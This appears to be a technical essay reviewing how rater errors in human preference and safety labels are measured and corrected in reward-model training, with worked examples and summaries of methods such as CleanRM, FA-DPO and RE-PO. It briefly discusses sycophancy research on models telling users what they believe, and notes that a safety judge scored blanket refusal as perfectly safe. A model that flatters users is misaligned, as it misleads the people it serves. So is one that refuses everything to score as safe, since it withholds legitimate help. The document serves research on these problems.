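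Flips limit how often raters choose even a vastly better response, whereas weak preferences only increase the gap in quality needed for raters to choose the better response nearly 100% of the time. Psychologists make the same distinction when they study perception. They call errors on easy cases *lapses*, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) estimates the lapse rate separately from people's sensitivity to small differences. However, *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) calls the estimation of lapse rates "notoriously prone to biases".

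Differences in taste cause a worse problem. If a quarter of raters never err but have exactly the opposite preferences from the rest, the formula for q is the same as with a 25% flip rate. The developer would need gold labels to learn whether the minority is wrong, and such labels exist only if the question has a right answer.

Experts can help further by grading each difference as clear, slight or none. Suppose raters pick the worse response in 10% of the clear pairs and 38% of the slight ones. If attentive raters would nearly always get the clear pairs right, ε is about 10%. Assuming the same flip rate for the slight pairs:

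0.38 = 0.10 + 0.80 × (1 − p), so p = 0.65

Even with no flips, raters would choose the worse response in 35% of the slight pairs. More attention checks would do little about that.

### How often people go against a reference, or themselves

Okabe and colleagues asked materials scientists to compare pairs of crystals by how flat their electronic bands were, a property that can point to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The scientists' votes disagreed with a standard numerical score 21% of the time, but the researchers estimated a flip rate of only about 5%. They used held-out comparisons for this estimate because, when a model fits its training choices almost perfectly, few of those choices will look like flips.

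Ten of the scientists judged the same 200 pairs. In 44 of the 45 pairings of scientists, the two disagreed less often than they would have if each had made independent errors around the score. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the scientists share a criterion that the score leaves out. A developer who treated the score as the correct answer would have counted many of these judgments as mistakes. But a shared mistake would also make the scientists agree more often, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that they were right.

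People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response again in 59% of the 29 comparisons where they had first called it slightly better, and in 74% of the 46 where they had called it much better. Near-ties would produce this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

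A much larger study shows why near-ties and flips need separate counts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between AI answers to medical questions and also score both answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Across about 5,160 comparisons, the chosen answer scored no better on harmlessness 46% of the time, which the researchers present as evidence that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But that 46% is made up of 42% ties, where the clinician had to choose on other grounds, and only 4% where the chosen answer scored worse. Among the 58% of comparisons where the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the more harmful answer about 7% of the time (4/58).

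Even that 7% only measures how often raters' choices contradicted their own scores, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who overlooked a dangerous dose would prefer the answer and also score it as harmless. An independent gold label could show a much higher flip rate.

### An audit of pairs where safety and appeal conflict

In most data, good responses are also appealing, so it is hard to tell whether raters are judging quality or appeal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs that the researchers had made at different levels of quality. About 66% of people's advantage over guessing was associated with length, but the better outputs were also longer, so the raters may have recognized quality or simply favored length. Pairs in which the better response is less appealing can help distinguish these explanations.

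An audit could go as follows:

1. Measure attributes such as length and confidence without using the raters' choices. Otherwise "attractive" may just mean "chosen".
2. Use a safety classifier to guess which response is safer. Oversample pairs in which that response looks less attractive, and include some other pairs for comparison.
3. Have experts decide which response is safer, without seeing the raters' choices, and grade the difference as clear, slight or none.
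4. Among the clear pairs, mark each choice as correct or a flip, and fit a logistic regression to find out how each attribute changes the odds of a flip.

With two attributes, the regression is:

log[P(flip) / (1 − P(flip))] = b₀ + b₁L + b₂C

Here L is 1 if the less safe response is longer and C is 1 if it is more confident. Otherwise they are 0. Suppose experts audit 200 pairs of each kind from the 2,000:

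| The less safe response is | Pairs in the full set | Flips among 200 audited | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither longer nor more confident | 800 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Longer only | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| More confident only | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Both | 800 | 59 | 29.5% |

The regression gives a b₁ of about 0.7 and a b₂ of about 1.4. Greater length therefore about doubles the odds of a flip, and greater confidence about quadruples them. The 95% intervals for these multipliers are wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 for length and 2.6 to 6 for confidence.

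Analyzing length alone would overstate its effect, because the longer responses are usually also the more confident ones. The flip rates of 7.5% and 25.5% in the first table suggest that length multiplies the odds of a flip by more than four, but much of that increase comes from confidence. The two groups in which only one attribute favors the less safe response help most to separate the effects. A random sample would contain few such pairs, and would need about 1,270 audits to estimate the effect of length as precisely as these 800 do.

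Weighting the groups by their true sizes gives the overall flip rate of 16.5%, against 15.4% without weights.

The regression can't prove that an attribute causes flips. Raters might wrongly prefer a long response because its dangerous sentence is harder to find, not because they like length. To test this, a developer could add harmless padding to the less safe response and show the original and padded versions to different raters.

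### Evidence that style misleads raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers and experts checked single responses, rather than pairs, for factual errors. The researchers instructed AI models to write more or less assertively. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the less assertive responses than in ordinary ones, while experts found fewer.

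In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers' comparisons gave short, correct answers an Elo rating of 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, and a gap of 8 points means that the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts caught most of the errors, but not all.

Agreement with the user is harder to study, because agreeing is often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, coding each feature as −1, 0 or +1. They then used a regression to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more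 than about 6 percentage points. Because the regression predicted people's choices rather than their errors, it doesn't show how often they were wrong to prefer the response that agreed with the user.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and, for each one, paired a helpful correction with a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The researchers had selected the persuasive answers from thousands of candidates, so ordinary responses would probably mislead fewer people.

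Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, divided existing comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
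| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, people favored agreement more on valid factual claims than on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, so it would be badly wrong to count every choice of the agreeable response as an error. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because its users favored agreement most on the invalid claims. But the agreeable response may have been better in other ways, so the 23.4 points aren't a flip rate. The validity labels also came from an AI grader, which in one check matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

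### When a split vote reflects taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why people choose differently. They used two datasets of general requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these and found ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Several causes can apply to one pair:

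| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
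| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences, and that treating the minority as noise is a mistake. Applying their categories takes some judgment. When three of the researchers labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

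Whether favoring the longer response counts as rater error depends on the question. Someone who likes detail can reasonably choose the longer response when asked which they prefer. If the question is which response is safer, a rater who chooses the longer one for its detail may mistakenly pick the less safe one.

The study also casts doubt on using a small gap in a reward model's scores as a sign of a near-tie. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at identifying the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. Models that predict a range of scores for each response did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but were still far from reliable. Experts' grades of the difference between the two responses are a safer guide.

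### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Developers might ask raters to explain their choices in order to catch flips. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if they were asked to explain a choice they hadn't made. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the worker one response as their selection and asked them to justify it. For each worker, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

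Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments found it in choices between photographs of faces. The workers' written reasons varied:

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Matched the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the response they had rejected | 21% |
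| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The 91% is not an error rate, because Wu changed the display after people had chosen and had no gold labels to show whether their original choices were right. A third of the justifications still fitted the original choice, so some workers remembered what they had liked, and others may have noticed a glitch and carried on. The page also hid the other response, which many annotation tools keep visible. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the rater made. Showing the same pair again later, in the opposite order, would be a better test.

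Wu also deliberately reversed labels before training reward models. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the models' ability to rank responses, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas nearly indifferent raters would get about half of them right, so the result doesn't show that ordinary disagreement on near-ties is as harmful. It does suggest that a consistent bias on close pairs, such as a habit of picking the longer response, could do serious damage. Training methods that allow for flips, such as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), also need to handle flips that depend on the responses' features.

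### Testing whether strain changes choices

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of judgments come from such raters, and the strain raises their chance of choosing a supportive response by δ, the overall share of judgments favoring that response rises by f × δ. If, for illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, the reward model would then score the supportive response about 0.12 higher.

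A shift that small is hard to find in pooled data. Telling 50% from 53% takes about 4,350 comparisons in each batch, by the earlier formula for detecting a change. Comparing strained raters with others would take only about 170 comparisons from each group, because the two groups differ by 15 points. Both figures assume independent judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

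The framework predicts that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires companies' private records. Its other four predictions concern the behavior of trained models. The planned pilot would collect responses to 200 prompts from three versions of one public model and check whether measures of emotional support are reliable and rise when users are in distress. The researchers report no results from it and acknowledge that even a positive result couldn't show that raters' strain was the cause. There is no direct evidence yet that strain changes preference labels in this way.

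A company could test the idea on its own raters with gold pairs in which the better response is the less comforting one. It would randomly assign the pairs to the start or end of a shift and compare how often raters wrongly chose the more comforting response. A higher rate at the end would show that judgment had changed during the shift, since random assignment rules out harder pairs as the explanation. Ordinary tiredness could have the same effect, so the company would also need to compare shifts with and without distressing material.

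## What the estimates change in training and oversight

A developer who knows the raters' miss rate and false-alarm rate can use them to correct totals, adjust a model trained on the raters' labels, and identify where better labels would help most.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose the developer in the running example trains a classifier on the 100,000 labels and blocks every response that scores above 50%. The classifier learns the chance r that a rater would flag a response, which differs from the chance q that the response is unsafe. As before, r = 0.04 + 0.66q, so a score of 50% corresponds to:

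q = (0.50 − 0.04) / 0.66 = 70%

The classifier therefore lets through responses that are between 50% and 70% likely to be unsafe. A threshold of 80% would block nothing, because raters flag a response that is certain to be unsafe only 70% of the time.

To block everything that is more likely unsafe than safe, the developer sets q to 0.5:

cut = f + (1 − m − f) / 2 = (1 − m + f) / 2 = 37%

The right cut depends only on the difference between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If raters erred 17% of the time in both directions, it would still be 50%. A small audit is enough to show that 50% is wrong for the raters in the example. The random audit of 1,000 responses put their miss rate between 18% and 45%, so with a 4% false-alarm rate the right cut is between 30% and 43%.

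With a very cautious cutoff, the error goes the other way. A developer who wants to block anything with a 5% chance of being unsafe, and sets the cutoff at a raw score of 5%, will block everything whose actual chance of being unsafe is above 1.5%. The correct raw-score cutoff is 7.3%.

Correcting for rater error doesn't change the order of the responses, because r rises whenever q does. A developer who sends the 5,000 highest-scoring responses to experts would pick the same 5,000 with or without the correction. This is true only if the error rates are the same for every kind of response. If raters miss 10% of blatant unsafe responses and 60% of disguised ones, they flag a disguised response that is certainly unsafe 40% of the time, but flag a response of the blatant kind 47% of the time when it is only 50% likely to be unsafe. The response less likely to be unsafe then gets the higher score,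 and no single threshold can correct for this.

### Correcting the loss

Loss correction adjusts for rater error during training. With a single pair of error rates, it has the same effect as moving the threshold, but it can also apply different rates to different responses.

The *loss* is the penalty a model receives when its prediction fits a label badly. Write ℓ_U for the penalty if the label is "unsafe" and ℓ_S for the penalty if it is "safe". The developer wants to replace these with new penalties, L_U and L_S, that average out to the right value despite the raters' errors:

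For an unsafe response: 0.70 × L_U + 0.30 × L_S = ℓ_U

For a safe response: 0.04 × L_U + 0.96 × L_S = ℓ_S

Solving the two equations gives:

L_U = [(1 − f)ℓ_U − mℓ_S] / (1 − m − f) = 1.45ℓ_U − 0.45ℓ_S

L_S = [(1 − m)ℓ_S − fℓ_U] / (1 − m − f) = 1.06ℓ_S − 0.06ℓ_U

A label of "unsafe" counts 1.45 times toward unsafe and −0.45 times toward safe, while a label of "safe" counts 1.06 times toward safe and −0.06 times toward unsafe. For a truly unsafe response, the weight on ℓ_U averages 0.70 × 1.45 − 0.30 × 0.06 = 1, and the weight on ℓ_S averages −0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 1.06 = 0. The errors also cancel for safe responses. With these weights, the 7,300 flags and 92,700 passes in the whole dataset add up to 5,000 unsafe responses, the true number.

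The correction leaves individual labeling errors in place and increases the effect of each label. It widens the gap between the two label values by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5, so the variance grows by a factor of 1.5², or about 2.3. The developer therefore needs about 2.3 times as many labels for the same precision. With much poorer raters, whose Youden's J was 0.3, the developer would need about 11 times as many.

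The corrected penalty can also be negative. Suppose the model gives a truly unsafe response a 99% chance of being unsafe. The ordinary penalty is 0.01. The corrected penalty is −2.08 if the rater flagged the response and 4.88 if the rater passed it. Weighted by how often the rater flags or passes such responses, these average 0.01, but a network that memorizes its training labels can push the penalty on every flagged response further below zero by becoming more certain that the response is unsafe.

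An alternative called *forward correction* avoids this by adjusting the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives a response a chance p of being unsafe, the developer converts p into the chance that the rater flags it, 0.04 + 0.66p, and compares that with the rater's label. The penalty for a label is then never negative and never more than 3.2. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model still learns the true probabilities, but the errors no longer cancel exactly at every step of training.

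### When the error rates are wrong

Either correction is only as good as the rates that go into it. This table shows what a classifier would block at a cut of 50% after correction with different rates:

| Rates used | Blocks responses whose true chance of being unsafe is above |
|---|---|
| No correction | 70% |
| Miss rate 30%, false-alarm rate 4% (true rates) | 50% |
| Miss rate 10%, false-alarm rate 4% | 65% |
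| Miss rate 40%, false-alarm rate 4% | 42% |
| Miss rate 4%, false-alarm rate 30% (rates swapped) | 89% |

Easy control items or blatant anchors would give the 10% miss rate. Using that rate is better than making no correction, but it removes only about a quarter of the problem. Overestimating the miss rate by 10 points does less harm than using 10%, at least at this threshold. Swapping the rates makes the classifier much worse than no correction, so it is worth checking which row of the matrix is which.

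Correcting for an average error rate also fails where errors vary between items. Even with the correct average, the classifier would block responses once they were 38% likely to be unsafe if their flaws would be blatant, but only at 92% if their flaws would be disguised. The correction still helps a little with disguised flaws, because the uncorrected classifier would never block those responses, but it does not help with flaws that every rater misses.

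### Error rates for each item

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use the corrected loss with a separate miss rate and false-alarm rate for every response. Each response typically has one label, so nobody can count how often raters err on it. Their method estimates the rates from a small set of gold labels:

1. A network reads each response and predicts its two error rates.
2. The rates turn the rater's label into an estimate of the true one, (label − f) / (1 − m − f), where "unsafe" is 1 and "safe" is 0.
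3. The method compares these estimates with the gold labels on similar responses. It calculates the lowest total cost of matching the two sets, where a match costs more if the responses differ in content or the labels differ. This calculation is called *optimal transport*.
4. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to lower that cost.
5. A reward model then learns from the raters' labels with the corrected loss.

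The researchers prove that the corrected loss is right on average if the error rates are right. Their proof that the estimated rates approach the true ones needs further assumptions. For instance, every response must have both truly safe and truly unsafe responses close to it, which is doubtful for a nerve agent recipe. Matching averages also doesn't fully determine the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If a kind of response is unsafe half the time and raters flag it 37% of the time, they could have a 30% miss rate and a 4% false alarm rate, or a 26% miss rate and no false alarms. Both pairs give the reward model the same average target, so the ambiguity matters less for training than for understanding how the raters err.

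To test the method, the researchers treated the existing labels in three datasets as correct. They set aside 5% as gold and changed some of the rest artificially, using a model trained on the original labels to decide how likely each one was to change. One dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, rates how harmful responses are. The table shows how much of the variation in its correct labels each reward model's scores explained (R², where 1 is perfect):

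| Training method | R² |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for everything | 0.689 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 0.702 |
| CleanRM's error rates with forward correction | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 |

Letting the rates vary seems to matter a great deal, but the method in the second row is a weak baseline. It uses the same rate for misses and false alarms, so part of CleanRM's advantage may come from separating the two. Gold Loss Correction, which estimates a full transition matrix from gold labels, is closer to what a developer with an ordinary audit could do. CleanRM also had the highest R² on the other two datasets. However, several methods had a smaller average absolute error.

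Pan and colleagues then used some of the reward models to train two language models for 20 steps, and tested these on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. An AI judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Higher scores are safer, up to a maximum of 1:

| Language model | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B | TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
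| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | No correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | TrainRef | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

These large improvements are the most direct evidence that correcting for label errors makes a trained model safer. However, the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The judge's own errors could also affect the scores. More importantly, the label errors were artificial, and their probabilities came from a model much like the one that had to estimate them. Human errors are probably harder to predict. The "correct" labels were the dataset's own, so any mistakes that people and AI systems had made in producing them were treated as correct.

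In the running example, a 5% gold sample would require 5,000 expert labels, or about 250 hours at 3 minutes each. Fewer may be enough, since R² on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed above 0.80 when the researchers used a fifth of their gold labels, even with an average error rate of 20%. A fifth would be 1,000 labels in the running example, but only about 50 of those responses would be unsafe, which is very few for estimating how the miss rate varies. The method also handles only judgments of single responses, and comparisons need a different loss.

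### Correcting choices between two responses

The simplest correction for comparisons is *robust DPO*, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. It uses the corrected loss above, with a single flip rate ε in place of both error rates. In the audit of pairs, raters picked the less safe response 16.5% of the time. Setting ε to 0.165 gives each recorded choice a weight of 1.25 toward the chosen response and −0.25 toward the other.

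A single rate can make a directional bias worse. In those 2,000 pairs, the longer response was the safer one half the time, but raters chose it 59% of the time. Correcting that share with one flip rate gives:

(0.59 − 0.165) / (1 − 2 × 0.165) = 63%

The corrected labels favor long responses even more than the raters did. The remedy is to use the two flip rates the audit found, 25.5% when the safer response is shorter and 7.5% when it is longer:

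(0.59 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255 − 0.075) = 50%

The training loss then gives a rater's choice a weight of 1.38 if it was the shorter response and 1.11 if it was the longer one, because raters are more often right when they pick the shorter response.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair instead of using one rate for all pairs. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate without gold labels, using the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and how strongly the model prefers one over the other. Training alternates between improving the language model and improving these predictions.

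FA-DPO is a form of forward correction, and it treats suspicious labels quite differently from robust DPO. The table shows how hard each method pushes the model toward the recorded choice, assuming a flip rate of 16.5%:

| Model's current probability for the recorded choice | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

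When the model strongly prefers the response that a label marks as worse, ordinary DPO makes a large update toward the label, and robust DPO makes an even larger one. FA-DPO makes only a small update, since the label may well be flipped. If its estimated flip rate for a pair is above 50%, it updates the model away from the label. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the model's mistakes.

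Xu and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets and trained a small model, Pythia-1B. They then measured how often it ranked the better response higher on unaltered test pairs:

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
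| HH_Golden | None | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO performs almost as well when 40% of the labels are wrong, but the researchers used a rule to choose which labels to flip. They scored each pair with a formula based on the kinds of features FA-DPO uses, then flipped the pairs that scored above a threshold. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths of the responses, but real flips are still unlikely to be so regular. FA-DPO also uses the absolute difference in length, which doesn't show which response is longer, so it can't directly represent a habit of favoring the longer one.

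### Estimating reliability while training

The remaining methods look for unreliable raters. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, describe a method they now call RE-PO, which gives each rater a single reliability score, η. If the language model currently gives the recorded choice a probability p, the chance that the label is right is:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

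For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the probability w that a label is correct is 0.9 if the model assigns that label a probability of 50%, and 0.5 if the model assigns it 10%. Training gives the recorded choice a weight of w and the opposite choice a weight of 1 − w. The rater's new reliability is the average w across their labels, and the process repeats. This is the expectation-maximization algorithm from the Dawid–Skene model, except that the language model takes the place of the other raters.

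The researchers prove that the scores converge to the raters' true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give wrong labels high confidence. For example, a model that already favored confident answers would give the highest reliability scores to raters who shared that bias.

On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, a Mistral model trained with RE-PO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for DPO and 28.1% for Robust DPO. RE-PO's gain depended on a well-chosen starting estimate of rater reliability, and other starting estimates gave about 31%. The training data didn't identify individual raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 36.7%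 to 41.1%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which applies the Dawid–Skene model before training starts. Each annotator gets a confusion matrix with three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO discards pairs whose most probable label is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. In the version the researchers favored, an evenly split vote has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88.

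With the same Llama 3 model and MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the new labels, since leaving out the weights still gave 37.5%. In a few other tests, RGPO did slightly worse than the standard method. Unlike the CleanRM and FA-DPO experiments, these used real disagreements between people. But RGPO counted 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging, and most disagreement in that dataset is about taste. Some of the improvement may come from ignoring pairs where neither answer is better, which has little to do with rater error.

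| Method | What it estimates or needs | Uses gold labels | Separates errors by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction after an audit | One miss rate and one false-alarm rate | Yes | Yes |
| CleanRM | Both rates for each response | Yes | Yes |
| Robust DPO | One flip rate, which the developer supplies | Only if an audit provides the rate | No |
| FA-DPO | A flip rate for each pair | No | No |
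| RE-PO | A reliability score for each rater | No | No |
| RGPO | A confusion matrix for each rater | No | Only by position, and for ties |

RE-PO and RGPO were tested mainly on general helpfulness. Neither can detect an error that the model and nearly all raters make, so for safety labels they can supplement an audit but not replace it.

### Dropping or replacing suspect labels

A developer can also remove doubtful labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the group that developed CleanRM. SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and ignores the labels that fit worst. The best share of labels to keep was roughly 1 minus the error rate, so an overall error rate is useful for this method. In the running example, the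 share to keep would be about 95%.

SelectiveRM needs no gold labels beyond that, and it reached an R² of 0.769 in the CleanRM tests. Its effect on safety after training was small. On HarmBench, for example, one language model's score rose from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly when errors look like a consistent pattern. Raters passed 1,200 of the 2,000 disguised responses and flagged 800, and their misses could be such a pattern. A filter that removes labels that differ from their neighbors could discard the 800 correct flags and keep the 1,200 misses.

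Replacing labels avoids this if someone reliable makes the new ones. *RLTHF* (2025) supports choosing carefully which items people label. An AI model first labels everything, a reward model's scores help locate the likely mistakes, and people correct them. On two datasets, this matched training on full human labels with 6% to 7% of the human work. The method assumes human labels are correct, so in an audit setting ordinary raters would have to supply the initial labels and experts the corrections.

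In the running example, having experts relabel only the suspicious passed responses and the flagged ones leaves 300 of the 5,300 errors, if the experts make no mistakes, and takes about an eighth of the 5,000 hours needed to relabel everything. Relabeling the 5,000 suspicious passed responses takes 250 hours and corrects 1,200 of the 1,500 misses. Relabeling the 7,300 flagged responses takes another 365 hours and removes all 3,800 false alarms.

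The result depends on how well the developer can find suspicious labels. In the SelectiveRM paper, a program for detecting labeling errors flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of those in Helpful and Harmless. Many of the flagged labels in Helpful and Harmless are probably near-ties, and checking all 125,334 of these flagged labels would take experts more than 6,000 hours at the same pace.

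A developer who relabels must also stop using the original error rates. After the repair above, 4.7% of the labels are "unsafe", close to the true 5%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original rates would change that estimate to 1.1%. Using those rates in the loss correction would cause the same kind of error.

Correction takes less work than relabeling and suits a large training set, where errors can average out and error rates are reasonably stable. Relabeling is better when individual labels matter, such as in a test set or a decision about whether to block a particular response. Of the two, only relabeling can help with flaws that every rater misses, if the experts can see them and the search reaches the responses that contain them.

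### Fixing the source of the errors

Both approaches leave the raters as they are, so the next batch will contain the same kinds of mistakes. An audit that records why each label was wrong can show whether some other change would prevent them.

If experts and raters disagree mostly about one rule, the developer should rewrite the guidelines first, as BeaverTails did with its definition of harm. Correcting the loss instead would compensate for errors caused by a badly worded question without fixing the question.

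If some raters are much worse than others, retraining or reassignment can help. In the pool where half the raters miss 10% of unsafe responses and half miss 50%, retraining the second group to match the first would cut misses from 1,500 to 500. Reassignment depends less on raters improving. In the earlier case where raters miss 20% of unsafe responses in English but 60% of those in other languages, sending the non-English responses to fluent raters who miss 20% would cut misses to 1,000.

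When errors are fairly independent, a second opinion can remove many of them, but the direction of the errors determines which responses need one:

| Rule | Extra judgments | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 0 | 1,500 | 3,800 |
| Recheck passed responses, and flag if either rater does | 92,700 | 450 | 7,448 |
| Recheck flagged responses, and flag only if both raters do | 7,300 | 2,550 | 152 |

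Rechecking only the flagged responses takes little work and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it increases the misses by 70%. This may be acceptable for deciding which user accounts to suspend, but it would be a poor way to screen training data for dangerous content. Rechecking the passed responses works less well if raters share errors. With the blatant and disguised responses, it would leave 750 misses instead of 450.

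Any of these changes alters the error rates, so the developer needs a new audit afterwards. The new rates can also help with oversight, for example in a debate between AI systems, where they would provide some evidence that human error stays within the limit Irving's protocol requires.

### What companies are known to do

The best public evidence comes from content moderation, where Facebook's CLARA and Pinterest's system both used measured error rates. In work on language models, the BeaverTails project acted on its label checks, and OpenAI tested its contractors with inserted bugs.

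There is much less evidence that AI companies correct the training loss with measured error rates. Employees of the social media company Xiaohongshu helped write the CleanRM and SelectiveRM papers, and employees of the car maker Li Auto helped write the RE-PO paper. All three papers report experiments on public datasets and openly available models, so they don't show whether either company uses the methods in its products.
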